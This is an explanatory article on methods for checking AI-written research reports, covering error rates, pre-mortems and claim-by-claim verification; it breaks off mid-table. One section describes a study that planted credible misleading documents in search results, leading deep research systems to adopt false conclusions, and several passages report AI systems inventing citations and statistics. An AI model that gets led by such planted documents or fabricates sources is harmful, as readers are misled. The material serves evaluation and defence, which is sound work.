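# Structured critique methods for checking AI-generated research reports

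## Errors in AI-written research reports and the methods for finding them

Structured critique methods, such as pre-mortem analysis, adversarial review, steelmanning and devil's advocacy, are set procedures for finding faults in reasoning. Each gives the reviewer, who may be a person or a language model, a specific task instead of a general request for comments. AI-written research reports are an obvious place to use these methods because a report can contain hundreds of statements, many with citations, and some of those citations do not support the sentences they follow.

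A research report here means a long, cited answer to a research question, and a claim is one statement in it that a reader can check on its own. A claim is unsupported when the available evidence contradicts it or fails to establish it, whether or not it cites a source. Citation support is narrower and concerns only whether the cited source contains what the claim asserts, regardless of whether the claim is true.

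### How a deep research system writes a report

Developers call the programs that produce these reports deep research systems. OpenAI, Google, xAI and Perplexity each offer one, and several open-source versions exist. The system's language model first plans by splitting the user's question into smaller ones. It then runs web searches, opens some of the results, takes notes, and uses the notes to decide what to search for next. After some number of rounds, it merges the notes into a draft and attaches citations. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle of five actions (plan, search, read, analyse, synthesise), each of which updates a store of evidence and intermediate conclusions. The model writes the final report from that store. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same loop for commercial systems, with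 a verification step at the end.

Many systems divide the work among several language-model agents. A searcher condenses web pages, a researcher turns the condensed text into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the report. The agent that writes a sentence may therefore never have seen the page it cites. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) compare this to a game of telephone. They ran three open-source systems on 20 questions and checked sampled sentences from each agent against the material that agent had received. Agents that handled one document at a time made the fewest mistakes, in 0.9% to 14.9% of their sampled output. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, the agent that summarised all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62.0% of sampled sentences.

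Hirsch and colleagues also traced faulty sentences in the finished reports to their origin. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the faults began with the orchestrator. Most of those were citation faults, where the information was in the notes but the citation was missing or incomplete, and about 30% were inventions. In TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, 95% of the final errors were inventions, often a precise statistic attached to a source that does not contain it. These percentages are approximate, because a language model (GPT-5 mini) assigned the labels and matched human judges on 76% of a 50-sentence sample. They still give checkers a practical reason to open the original source, since the system's own notes may already contain the mistake, and the orchestrator can produce an inaccurate sentence when it merges accurate notes.

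Errors can also come from misleading documents in the search results. Zhu and colleagues wrote documents supporting a false conclusion for each of 100 research questions and inserted them into the search results of two open-source systems and Gemini Deep Research. None of the reports adopted the false conclusion without such a document, but an average of 54.7% did with one. It made little difference whether the document appeared near the top or the bottom of the results. Five language models, including the three that ran the open-source systems, had each identified every one of these documents as misleading when asked to check it directly. The researchers made the documents look credible, by default as papers from high-authority institutions, so the 54.7% figure measures how susceptible the systems are to such documents, not how often they adopt false conclusions from the ordinary web. A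 reviewer who only compared a report that adopted the false conclusion with its citations would find nothing wrong.

### Kinds of error

*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed classification of these errors. It lists 22 types, drawn from mistakes the team found in real reports and grouped by the stage of research at which they arise.

Collection errors are sourcing errors, such as a reference that does not exist or a real finding credited to the wrong paper. One report in the study stated that 75% of American participants in the 2024 PILLAR trial preferred an injectable HIV-prevention drug to daily pills, but cited a press release from the manufacturer that mentions neither the trial nor the figure. Haque and colleagues found a case in which the claim was true (Synopsys was buying Ansys, another software company, for about $35 billion) but the cited web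 address had apparently never existed.

Invented references have reached published work. In October 2025 the Associated Press reported that Deloitte Australia would refund part of the A$440,000 the Australian government had paid for a report that cited nonexistent academic papers and included a made-up quotation from a court judgment. Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, had noticed the invented references after the government put the report online. In the corrected version, the firm disclosed that it had used a generative AI tool. Although this report was only written with AI help, the unedited output of deep research systems can contain the same fault.

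In an analysis error, the system uses a real and relevant source but misreads it or combines it wrongly with another. A report in the DeepFact study cited a paper on language learners as finding that hope and enjoyment were associated with higher engagement, at a correlation of 0.798, while anxiety reduced participation. The correlation is in the paper, but it is for "achievement emotions" as a single quantity, and the researchers had not separated pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones. Such an error is harder to catch than an invented reference because a reader who looks for the number in the paper will find it.

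Generalisation errors extend a sound finding beyond its evidence, by dropping a qualifier or by applying a result from one setting to all settings. One report called reinforcement learning (training software by trial and reward) the most promising approach to scheduling construction projects under changing conditions. Recent reviews describe the approach as promising but contain few direct comparisons with alternatives, so the expert who checked the sentence marked it inconclusive.

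Omission should be treated as a fourth kind of error. Huang and colleagues class missing counter-evidence as a collection error and one-sided selection as an analysis error, but omission poses a different problem for a reviewer because there is no faulty sentence to find. Every claim in a report can be accurate while the report leaves out the study that would have changed its conclusion. Some indirect evidence suggests that current systems are prone to this. In *DEER*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) scored reports on 50 expert-level tasks and found deep research systems particularly weak at stating what a report covers and leaves out. The systems also tended to rely on few references. Neither result proves that the reports omitted contrary evidence, but both make such an omission harder for a reader to notice.

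### How often the claims are unsupported

Published error rates vary widely, mostly because researchers count different things. Haque and colleagues asked four commercial systems for stock-market research on 25 large American companies and compared each claim with the page it cited. They summarise the share of claims that the citations could not verify as 10–20%, but five of the eight figures in their detailed results are higher. Reports averaged between 19 and 30 claims. Across the two report formats tested, the unverified share was 14% and 17% for OpenAI's system (running the o3 model), 24% and 19% for Perplexity's, 30% and 55% for Google's (Gemini 2.5 Pro), and 47% and 59% for xAI's (Grok 4). Newer models have since overtaken all four systems, which date from 2025.

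A claim that fails verification may still be true. In Gemini's worse format, 43% of claims failed because the link was too general, changed over time or would not open, and only 12% because the cited page lacked the claim. Reports by human analysts were also imperfect. GPT-5.2 searched the web for evidence on one firm's professional reports, which often lack citations, and could confirm 76% of the claims. It marked about 5% as errors, though some were apparently only rounding differences.

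Huang and colleagues' benchmark, DeepFact-Bench, gives a higher figure on a stricter question, whether the wider scientific literature supports the claim. Its test set has 621 claims from 15 reports, including 120 with errors that the researchers planted to test the people and programs doing the checking. Of the other 501 claims, 27.0% were unsupported. This is not an estimate for a typical report, because the researchers deliberately chose the claims that mattered most to a report's argument and gave extra weight to those that an automatic checker had already marked as doubtful. They also counted a whole sentence as unsupported if any part of it was.

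A low rate per claim can still leave a large share of reports with something wrong in them. Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, had four AI systems write 1,440 short investment memos from company filings, with no web search, and extracted 77,272 claims. The filings contradicted only 1.17% to 1.77% of the claims, depending on the system. Yet between 37% and 41% of the memos contained at least one contradicted claim. If each of *n* claims has the same independent chance *p* of being wrong, the chance that a document contains at least one error is

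1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

The system running GPT-5.5 made about 63 claims per memo with an error rate of 1.77%, so the formula predicts errors in roughly two out of three memos. The actual share was 37% because the errors clustered. Memos with at least one contradicted claim had three on average. For that system at least, finding one error is a good reason to check the rest of the memo more closely. Human reviewers confirmed 94% of a sample of the "contradicted" verdicts, but the paper has no completed audit of the claims that its checking program passed, so the error counts may be too low.

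*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) compared AI-written answers with the matching reviews in the Cochrane database, a collection of systematic reviews of medical evidence. Between 94% and 100% of the answers contained at least one fact that the matching review did not support. For OpenAI's o3 deep research system, the reviews supported 60.9% of the individual facts. A fact can be missing from a review and still be true, so these figures measure agreement with Cochrane more than error.

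*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) reports that a checker who reads only the opening of each cited passage gets a rate of unsupported claims several times too high.

### An invented example

Suppose that an AI system has written a report on whether a four-day working week raises productivity, and has concluded that it does. The report is invented, and so are its sources. It has four features that matter for testing the methods:

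- (a) It contains the sentence "output per worker rose 20%", citing a survey in which 20% of staff said that their output had improved.
- (b) It draws a conclusion about the whole economy from 40 firms that volunteered for the scheme, with no comparison group.
- (c) It does not mention a controlled trial that found no effect.
- (d) It contains the sentence "sick leave fell by two thirds", which is surprising but correctly cited.

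Feature (a) is an analysis error. The survey exists and contains the number 20, but the report treats a share of people as an amount of output. If a fifth of the staff each produced 5% more and everyone else stayed the same, average output would rise by 1%. The figure is also self-reported. Feature (b) is a generalisation error because firms that volunteer may differ from firms that do not. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell what would have happened anyway. Feature (c) is an omission.

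Feature (d) is not an error, but it is included because a reviewer looking for mistakes will be tempted to criticize it. The invented report cites only real sources, so a reader who checked only that each source exists would approve it.

### Four methods and the questions behind them

In a pre-mortem, reviewers assume that the work has already failed and list possible reasons why. For example, they might imagine that an employer relied on the four-day-week report and regretted it, then ask what most likely went wrong. Each reason they list is only a possible fault until someone checks it.

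In adversarial review, a reviewer is assigned to find errors in the report. The reviewer identifies which statements are wrong and gives the evidence for each error, but doesn't have to give an overall opinion of the report.

Steelmanning means putting a position in its strongest form before judging it. The reviewer then checks whether the objections still apply to that version. An objection to careless wording may no longer apply, but the objection that (b) lacks a comparison group probably still will.

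A devil's advocate is assigned to argue against the conclusion, whatever he or she believes. To make the best case for the opposite answer, the advocate has to look outside the report, where the missing trial in (c) is.

All four methods produce criticisms, which can be as mistaken as the report. Someone has to compare the disputed claim with the evidence, by hand or with an automated claim verifier, and an adjudicator (a person or a model) has to decide whether the criticism is correct. Specialists working alone are less reliable at this than one might expect. Researchers studying these methods have tested reviewers on AI-written reports and on human-written papers, and have also studied human groups making decisions. A good result in one of these settings may not carry over to another.

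### Recall, precision and false alarms

Recall and precision measure how well a reviewer does. Recall is the share of the errors in a report that the reviewer finds, and precision is the share of the reviewer's criticisms that are correct. A criticism of something that is not wrong, such as the sick-leave figure in (d), is a false alarm.

Take a report with 200 claims, of which 20 are wrong. A reviewer finds 70% of the wrong claims and also flags 10% of the 180 sound ones. That makes 14 true criticisms and 18 false alarms:

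- recall = 14 / 20 = 70%
- precision = 14 / (14 + 18) = 44%

A reviewer who clears nine out of ten sound claims still raises more false alarms than it finds real errors, because the report contains far more sound claims than errors. Six errors also remain in the report.

Precision depends heavily on how many of the claims are wrong. If only 2% of the 200 claims were wrong, close to the rate in the investment memos, the same reviewer's precision would fall to about 13%. At 27%, the rate among the high-risk claims in DeepFact-Bench, it would rise to 72%. This is one reason to direct reviewers to the claims most likely to be wrong instead of spreading them evenly over the text. A test with many planted errors will also overstate a reviewer's precision on a report with few errors.

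Both numbers are calculated from the claims in a report, so they don't measure omissions. A reviewer could score 100% on both for the four-day-week report without learning that the controlled trial exists.

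## Pre-mortem: assuming the report has failed, to decide what to check

Few reviewers have time to check every claim in a long report, so they need a way to decide what to check first. One way is a pre-mortem, in which reviewers imagine that the report has failed and list the possible reasons. The method comes from project management, where a team applies it to a plan before starting work.

### Klein's procedure

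The psychologist Gary Klein developed the method for project teams. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, describes a typical session:

1. The team hears a briefing on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. The team has to treat this as a fact.
3. For a few minutes everyone works alone, writing down every reason they can think of for the failure, including those they would normally keep to themselves for fear of being impolitic.
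4. Starting with the project manager, each person reads out one reason that nobody else has given. They keep going round until the list is complete.
5. After the session, the project manager goes through the list looking for ways to strengthen the plan.

Klein's article has no ranking step, but a team with thirty reasons will need one before it can decide what to change. The Public Health Foundation's *Pre Mortem Analysis*, a guide that follows the account in Klein's book *The Power of Intuition*, allows about an hour for the exercise and recommends a strong facilitator.

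Step 2 uses what psychologists call prospective hindsight, which means imagining that an event has already happened and then explaining it. In an ordinary review, the leader asks what might go wrong, and a team that likes its plan can answer "not much". The team can't give that answer in a pre-mortem, because it has to assume the plan failed. Klein also argues that people often keep quiet about their doubts during planning, and that a pre-mortem helps by making it their task to voice them.

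Klein's two main examples fit the social argument best. One project was meant to give military air-campaign planners new algorithms. During the pre-mortem, a man who had been silent throughout a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on some of the laptops in the field. The developers already had a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. In the other session, a senior executive said a research project had "failed" because the team had too little time to prepare a business case before a corporate review. Nobody had raised the deadline in the 90-minute kickoff meeting.

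In both cases, somebody in the room already knew about the problem. But the error in an AI-written report may be in a source that none of the reviewers has opened. A pre-mortem can bring out what reviewers know or suspect, but they can't learn from it what a cited survey contains.

### Adapting it to a report

For a report, the announcement can be "Six months from now, this report has been withdrawn. Why?" Reviewers should read the report first, just as Klein's team hears a briefing, and each should list possible reasons before seeing anyone else's list. With a language model, the nearest equivalent to these separate lists is running the same prompt in several separate conversations.

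The failure reviewers are asked to imagine affects the reasons they give. If they imagine an employer who adopted a four-day week and regretted it, many of their reasons will be about the employer, such as managers resisting the change or a recession starting. Those are reasonable worries about a policy, but they don't help find mistakes in the report. Imagining that the report has been withdrawn keeps reviewers' attention on its text and evidence.

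Step 5 needs a bigger change because a report's errors already exist. A project manager can guard against a future failure without knowing whether it will happen, but someone can check now whether each reason on the report's list is true. An editor who copied the project manager and added a safeguard for every reason would fill the report with hedges and might not correct any errors.

Each reason given for the report's imagined failure has to become a check on a specific claim. The check should identify the sentence, the document to open, and what the reviewer would find there if the sentence were wrong. For example, "The statistics were unreliable" is too vague to check, but it could become "Open the survey and see whether 20% is a rise in output or a share of the staff." If a reason concerns something missing from the report, the check is a search for it. If nobody can turn a reason into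 either kind of check, it should come off the list.

The table shows what a pre-mortem on the invented four-day-week report might produce.

| Imagined reason for the withdrawal | Claim | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The main figure did not mean what the report said | (a) "output per worker rose 20%" | Open the survey and read the question that staff answered | Error: 20% is a share of staff |
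| The firms were unusual | (b) the conclusion about the whole economy | Find out how the 40 firms joined and whether there was a comparison group | Error: they volunteered, and there was none |
| The report left out better evidence | (c) no single sentence; the overall conclusion | Search for controlled trials of shorter working weeks | Error, if the search finds the trial |
| A startling figure was invented | (d) "sick leave fell by two thirds" | Open the cited source and look for the figure | No error |
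| A recession made shorter hours unaffordable | None | None | Dropped |

The pre-mortem fills in only the first column. Until someone opens the sources, (a) and (d) look much the same because each is a striking number that might be wrong.

Fault (b) is the easiest of the three real faults to suspect. Anyone who knows a little about study design will wonder about volunteers, and the report itself may say how the firms joined. Fault (a) is harder because the number 20 is in the survey, so the reviewer has to suspect that it measures something else. A pre-mortem is more likely to raise (c) than reading the report sentence by sentence, since "it left something out" is a natural answer to why a report was withdrawn. But a reviewer would give that answer just as naturally if no contrary trial existed, so only a search can settle whether one does.

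The order of the checks depends mostly on how much of the conclusion rests on each claim, how likely the claim is to be wrong, and how long the check takes. The first two considerations also guide the sampling of claims in a full evidence check. Here (a) should come first, because it is the report's main productivity figure and takes minutes to check. Features (b) and (c) could each undermine the conclusion but may take longer to check. The sick-leave figure can wait, since the conclusion about productivity doesn't depend on it.

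### Experiments on people

Researchers have measured several effects of pre-mortems that are easy to confuse. A pre-mortem may lead people to give more reasons for a failure, or to feel less confident in a plan, without helping them find more of its real problems.

The best-known number comes from a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. Klein wrote that the study found that prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". But according to *The premortem*, Collins's review of the research, people who imagined that an event had certainly happened produced about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. Mitchell, Russo and Pennington did not assess the quality of the reasons, so their result does not support the word "correctly" in Klein's summary.

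A 30% longer list of possible faults may contain more real errors or only more mistaken ones, and the 1989 result is compatible with either outcome. Suppose a reviewer lists ten possible faults, four of them real, and a longer list adds three more. If all three are mistaken, the reviewer has found no more errors, and precision has fallen from 40% to 31%. If all three are real, the reviewer has found seven errors instead of four.

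The evidence on confidence is more consistent. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had 178 university students each use one of five methods to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. According to Collins, imagining that the plan had failed lowered confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. The students then proposed solutions, and confidence rose most in the pre-mortem group. A team that revises a report after a pre-mortem might also become more confident, whether or not the revisions fixed anything.

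*Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) found a similar drop in confidence among 53 students judging a much smaller plan, a university's demand that everyone change their email password within five days of a possible security breach. Students rated their confidence in the plan from 0 to 100 before and after the exercise. Those who imagined complete failure lowered their ratings more than those who imagined complete success or did an unrelated task, and the effect was large (0.81 standard deviations). In a second experiment with 43 students, doing the pre-mortem alone or in a group made no significant difference. This is mildly encouraging for a reviewer with no team, though such a small sample could easily miss a moderate difference.

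Lowering confidence in a claim is an improvement only if the confidence was too high. Someone who becomes less sure of both (a) and (d) in the four-day-week report has moved closer to the truth about (a) but further from it about (d).

The largest set of studies, *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021), also found an unwelcome side effect. It included three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 participants in total. People predicted basketball playoffs (937 participants) or fantasy football results (708), set themselves a health goal (615), or solved anagrams (85). Some did a pre-mortem, while others, depending on the study, imagined a good outcome, imagined an outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or did no exercise.

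The pre-mortem lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success. It also led people to blame their imagined failures more on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather, and less on their own skill or effort. When participants then had a chance to improve their results, for example by doing research or updating a prediction, the pre-mortem group was no more likely to take it.

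The participants were individuals thinking about their own performance. A reviewer checking someone else's report has less reason to make excuses, so the shift in blame may not occur. The lack of any effect on what people did is more worrying, because a list of suspicions is useless if nobody opens the sources. Linking each suspected reason for failure to a claim and a document is a sensible precaution against both problems, although Gandhi and colleagues did not test it.

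The best evidence on whether pre-mortems find more real problems comes from an experiment by Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016), which Collins describes. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or the pre-mortem. Every team then had 45 minutes to find the risks in the same plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. A panel of senior academics scored the risks without knowing which method had produced them. The pre-mortem teams identified significantly more risks that the panel rated as both creative and plausible, and they proposed better changes to the plan.

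The scenario came from a real project, so the panel could also compare the teams' lists with serious problems that the original planners had missed. The pre-mortem teams identified more of these. This measures error-finding much more directly than counting reasons does, because the problems had actually happened. However, with four to six people per team, there can have been only 17 to 25 teams, all working on a single scenario. The experiment also compared pre-mortems with brainstorming, so a reviewer who would otherwise have checked claims against their sources may gain less.

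*Improving Planning* (Peabody, 2017) reports a field experiment at Michigan Technological University that measured performance directly. In teams, 52 Army cadets completed six field exercises under time pressure, using a pre-mortem in half of them and a standard military method of evaluating plans in the other half. With the pre-mortem, teams committed fewer fouls and showed less fixation (getting stuck on one approach), and they took no longer to plan or carry out the exercises. This suggests that the plans got better, but it doesn't show how many flaws the cadets spotted beforehand.

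Peabody's two other experiments compared the pre-mortem with a similar exercise in which people imagined the worst case. Among 72 members of university organisations evaluating their own group's plan for an engineering task, the two methods produced about the same number of reasons and solutions. Among 82 people evaluating a complex and unfamiliar plan, the pre-mortem produced more reasons. In both experiments, the methods produced different kinds of reasons. A reviewer with time for a second round might therefore do better to switch to the worst-case exercise than to repeat the pre-mortem.

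In an article for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, a practitioner recalls leading a team that reviewed military concepts from 2002 to 2007. The practitioner reports that the team did a couple of dozen reviews and always learned something new from a pre-mortem. This recollection has no comparison group, so the team might have learned as much from another hour of ordinary discussion.

### Experiments on language models

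Neither these experiments nor the three tests on language models involved reviewing a research report. Two of the tests used forecasting questions, and the third was a set of demonstrations in a chat window.

The human results may not carry over to language models, because much of Klein's case rests on people who know about a problem but are afraid to mention it, and a model has no career to protect. The change in the question might still help, since it could lead a model to bring up information it would otherwise leave out.

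Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested 37 variations on a plain forecasting prompt, including a pre-mortem. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, all since overtaken. Each model gave probabilities for 100 yes-or-no questions that resolved in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability *p* and the outcome *o* (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not):

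Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*p*<sub>i</sub> − *o*<sub>i</sub>)²

Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The four models averaged between 0.208 and 0.227. In the main analysis, the pre-mortem prompt improved the score by 0.008, a difference well within what chance could produce (*p* = 0.77 after correction for the number of prompts). None of the other prompts significantly improved accuracy either, and two made it worse.

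A simpler analysis, which ignored that the same questions and models recurred throughout the data, gave more favorable results for some prompts. In that analysis, the pre-mortem's improvement was 0.013, which looked significant on its own (*p* = 0.019) but not after correction (*p* = 0.089). Three other prompts significantly improved accuracy even after correction. Two of them required the model to consider how often similar events happen, and the third required it to state a general principle first. A second study added the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini and tested longer prompts, some of which included the pre-mortem. None of these longer prompts significantly improved accuracy after correction in either analysis.

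The pre-mortem prompt in this study differed from Klein's method. Before giving a probability, the model had to imagine that the event had definitely happened and explain why, then imagine that it had definitely not happened and explain that. Explaining both outcomes creates less one-sided pressure than a pre-mortem puts on a team. The prompt also didn't make the models more cautious. Their forecasts were on average 15.4 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 13.4 for the plain prompt. This suggests that adding a paragraph of instructions may not improve a model's judgement, but it doesn't show whether the paragraph would help a model find faults in a finished text.

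*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to deciding what to check. It defines a crux as a factual sub-question that a model answers differently across repeated attempts at the same task, and whose answer could have changed the conclusion. For each of 15 events on the forecasting site Metaculus, GPT-5 nano searched the web and wrote about 30 separate forecasts. GPT-5.4 mini then compared the forecasts in pairs and extracted the questions on which they differed.

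GPT-5.4 tried to predict those questions from the wording of the event alone, using eleven different prompts, one of which was a pre-mortem. In the pre-mortem, the model had to assume that the consensus forecast had turned out to be badly wrong, then explain why it was too high and, separately, why it was too low. It then had to turn the explanations into factual questions, much as a reviewer turns reasons for a report's failure into checks.

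The predictions were poor. For each event, Reber and colleagues took 25 predicted questions and 25 actual ones, grouped those about the same thing, and counted the groups that contained both kinds. On average 39.9% did, compared with 70.9% when the researchers shuffled the "predicted" and "actual" labels at random. The two sets were largely about different things. For example, one event was whether the parent company of Frontier Airlines would file for bankruptcy. GPT-5.4 predicted disagreement about whether Frontier would keep enough cash, while some actual disagreements involved its score on a standard measure of bankruptcy risk and the restructuring of a rival, Spirit Airlines. The forecasting model had found both facts in its web searches.

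Asking for more specific questions raised the share of predicted questions that stated a particular value from about 12% to 86%, but the gap between the predicted and actual questions remained. A pre-mortem on a report could likewise produce precise checks of the wrong claims.

This is weak evidence against pre-mortems in particular, because Reber and colleagues pooled the questions from all eleven prompts and gave no separate score for the pre-mortem. GPT-5.4 also lacked the search results used to make the forecasts. The size of the gap is uncertain too, since a second set of predictions changed it by about ten percentage points. Every question counted equally in the scoring, so some of the missed ones may hardly have affected the forecasts.

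When GPT-5.4 mini drew its questions from a single finished forecast, 48.5% of the groups contained both kinds, slightly above the 44.0% expected from random labels. For the advance predictions on the same set of actual questions, the figure was 35.1%, against an expected 56.9%. If reports behave like forecasts, which is unknown, a model should do its pre-mortem from the finished report rather than from the title or the research question. Reber and colleagues leave open how to identify the cruxes of a report, which has no single probability that could differ between two versions.

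The simplest prompt of this kind is the question "Could you be wrong?", asked after the model has answered. Hills (2025), in *Could you be wrong*, borrowed the idea from pre-mortems and from research in which people consider the opposite of their first judgement. He demonstrated it on three problems with ChatGPT-4o, running each more than ten times, and reports comparable results with Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1.

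One demonstration involved an omission like (c). Hills asked ChatGPT about the "too much choice" effect, the idea that having more options makes people less ready to choose or less happy with their choice. The first answer described the effect and a famous experiment with jam, but omitted a meta-analysis of 50 experiments that had found an average effect of virtually zero. The answer to the follow-up question covered failed replications, publication bias and critical meta-analyses. In another demonstration, ChatGPT answered a multiple-choice question about a disease of the "Glianorex", an organ that researchers had invented to test whether models would admit ignorance. It identified the disease as apparently fictional only after the follow-up. In the third, ChatGPT had assigned words about home and family to "Sara" and words about careers to "John", and it identified the stereotype when Hills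 questioned this answer.

These examples show that a model can leave out relevant information that it could produce if asked. Without a search, asking would not turn up a trial too recent or obscure to be in the training data. Hills suggests repeating the question until the model has nothing new to add, which would also lengthen the list of things to check.

Hills did not measure accuracy or false alarms, and he already knew of a weakness in each of the three first answers. A fair test would also include correct answers. ChatGPT's replies began with an acknowledgment that the first answer could be wrong, which is true of almost any answer. A reply about the sick-leave figure in (d) might begin the same way and then list several plausible doubts. The useful part of such a reply is a specific statement that someone can look up, such as that failed replications exist.

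## Checking each claim against its evidence

An evidence check can confirm or dismiss the doubts that a pre-mortem raises. People and automated claim verifiers work in roughly the same order, splitting the report into claims, identifying the source each claim depends on, opening that source and giving a verdict.

### Splitting the report and sorting the claims

A checker who judges a sentence as a whole may overlook a false claim when the sentence contains several. Huang and colleagues give an example from a report on evaluating AI systems. According to one sentence in the report, the developers of an agent called DeepResearcher tested it on several sets of multi-hop questions (questions that require combining facts from different documents) and used a language model to grade the answers. The names of the test sets and the grading method were right, but researchers generally treat one of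 the sets, Natural Questions, as single-hop. DeepFact-Eval, the verifier that Huang and colleagues built, passed the whole sentence. Splitting the sentence would have produced a separate claim that Natural Questions is a multi-hop set. The team still judges whole sentences, partly because programs that split sentences also make mistakes.

After splitting, each claim has to make sense on its own. Nobody can check "it rose by 20%" without knowing what "it" is, so the checker replaces pronouns with names. Han and colleagues had people split two reports this way, which produced 728 claims. GPT-5 mini, given 20 sentences at a time with the full report for context, recovered about 91% of them, so the other 9% would have gone unchecked in every later step.

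Han and colleagues then sort claims into six types by whether a claim needs outside evidence and where in the report that evidence appears. The examples below are adapted from theirs.

| Type | Where the evidence is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | A citation in the same sentence | Multi-junction solar cells have passed 45% efficiency in the laboratory (with a citation) |
| B | A citation earlier in the same section | The gain comes from layering different semiconductors |
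| C | A citation in a previous section | Higher efficiency will reduce the land that solar farms need |
| D | None needed: the sentence recaps the report | This report has reviewed recent advances in solar technology |
| E | None needed: general knowledge or the author's own result | Photosynthesis converts light into chemical energy |
| F | Needed, but the report gives none | The panels can withstand a Category 4 hurricane |

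A checker can compare claims of types A, B and C with the report's own sources. In the reports that Han and colleagues examined, only 62.5% of these claims had a citation in the same sentence. A checker who looked up only those claims would have skipped more than a third of the claims that had a source somewhere in the report.

To reach the rest, the checker traces each uncited sentence back to the earlier sentences it depends on and borrows their citations. If *C*(*s*) is the set of citations in sentence *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the set of earlier sentences that *s* depends on, the sources to open are

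*V*(*s*) = *C*(*s*) ∪ ⋃<sub>*k* ∈ *R*(*s*)</sub> *C*(*k*)

Tracing raised the share of claims the program could check to about 91%. The program still has to find each claim in the borrowed source, since a source cited for an earlier sentence may not cover a later one.

A simpler method is to open every source cited near the claim. On 131 claims of types B and C, tracing found 74% of the right citations, and 71% of the citations it returned were right. Taking every citation within a 15-sentence window found 93% of the right ones, but only 56% of the citations taken were right. A person with time to open a few extra pages might reasonably prefer the wide window.

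The program doesn't check type F claims, although they lower a separate score for how well the report supports its claims with evidence. A human checker should check them, because a fabricated claim with no citation would be type F. These claims have no source to open, so the checker has to search for one.

Type E has a gap as well. A report's own calculations need no outside source, but they can still be wrong. Haque and colleagues found a stock-market report that assumed revenue growth of 8% a year from 2022 to 2029, while its own table had revenue rising from $128.7 billion to $250.0 billion. That is growth of almost 10% a year:

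(250.0 / 128.7)<sup>1/7</sup> − 1 ≈ 0.099

No citation check would have caught this, and a calculator does it in seconds.

### Giving a verdict

Four verdicts cover most cases:

- **Supported:** the evidence establishes every part of the claim, and no equally credible source contradicts it.
- **Partly supported:** the evidence establishes only some of the claim, or a weaker version of it.
- **Contradicted:** a reliable source conflicts with the claim, and no equally good source backs it.
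- **Not enough material:** the evidence is silent, too weak or evenly divided, or the checker could not open it.

Huang and colleagues use a similar scheme without "partly supported". One contradicted part makes the whole sentence contradicted, and one unresolved part makes an otherwise sound sentence inconclusive. A "partly supported" verdict helps someone revising the report, since it identifies what can stay, but it also makes error rates harder to compare. For example, Factcheck-Bench, a collection of fact-checked chatbot answers, has a "partially supported" label. When Huang and colleagues tested their verifier on it, they counted those claims as true, the reverse of the rule in their own benchmark.

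A case from Haque and colleagues shows how the verdicts work on a sentence split into separate claims. An AI-written report stated that in February 2024 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, had accepted commitments from Amazon about its marketplace and closed its investigation. The report cited the CMA's page about the case, but the timetable there dates both events to 3 November. So the acceptance and the closure are supported, and the date is contradicted. Someone who only confirmed that the page existed and concerned the right investigation would have passed all three claims.

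A verdict of "not enough material" needs a stated reason. A page may fail to open because of a paywall, a server error or a CAPTCHA, none of which affects whether the claim is true. Han and colleagues give such cases a separate "error" verdict, but their factuality score divides the number of supported claims by the number of all checkable ones, so a page that won't open can still lower it. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CompareDR*, audited their own verifier and found that it, too, had sometimes lowered a score because a source was inaccessible.

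The distinction can change which system looks more accurate. In one of the two report formats that Haque and colleagues tested, Google's system had a higher share of unverified claims (30%) than Perplexity's (24%). The table splits each percentage by cause.

| System | Claim missing from the cited page | Link unusable for checking |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11.2% | 2.9% |
| Google | 17.3% | 13.1% |
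| Perplexity | 18.5% | 5.9% |
| xAI | 34.1% | 12.7% |

On the first measure, Google's system did slightly better than Perplexity's. Its worse total came from its links.

When a source won't open, the checker can try an archived copy or look for the same fact elsewhere. Haque and colleagues did both when the page cited for the claim about Synopsys and Ansys wouldn't open. The Wayback Machine, a large archive of old web pages, had no copy. No archive holds every page, but if a page won't open and has no archived copy, that is good evidence that the system invented the address. Other sources confirmed the purchase, so the claim could stay once it had a real citation.

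### Citation support and truth

The Synopsys case needs separate verdicts on the citation and the claim. If the only verdict were "wrong", an editor might delete a true sentence, and if it were "right", the invented source would stay in the report. The table gives both verdicts for several real claims and for two from the invented report on the four-day week.

| Claim | Does the cited source contain it? | Is it true? | Correction |
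|---|---|---|---|
| The CMA closed its Amazon case in February 2024 (Haque and colleagues) | No, the page gives 3 November | No | Change the date |
| Synopsys was buying Ansys for about $35 billion (Haque and colleagues) | No such page found | Yes | Replace the citation |
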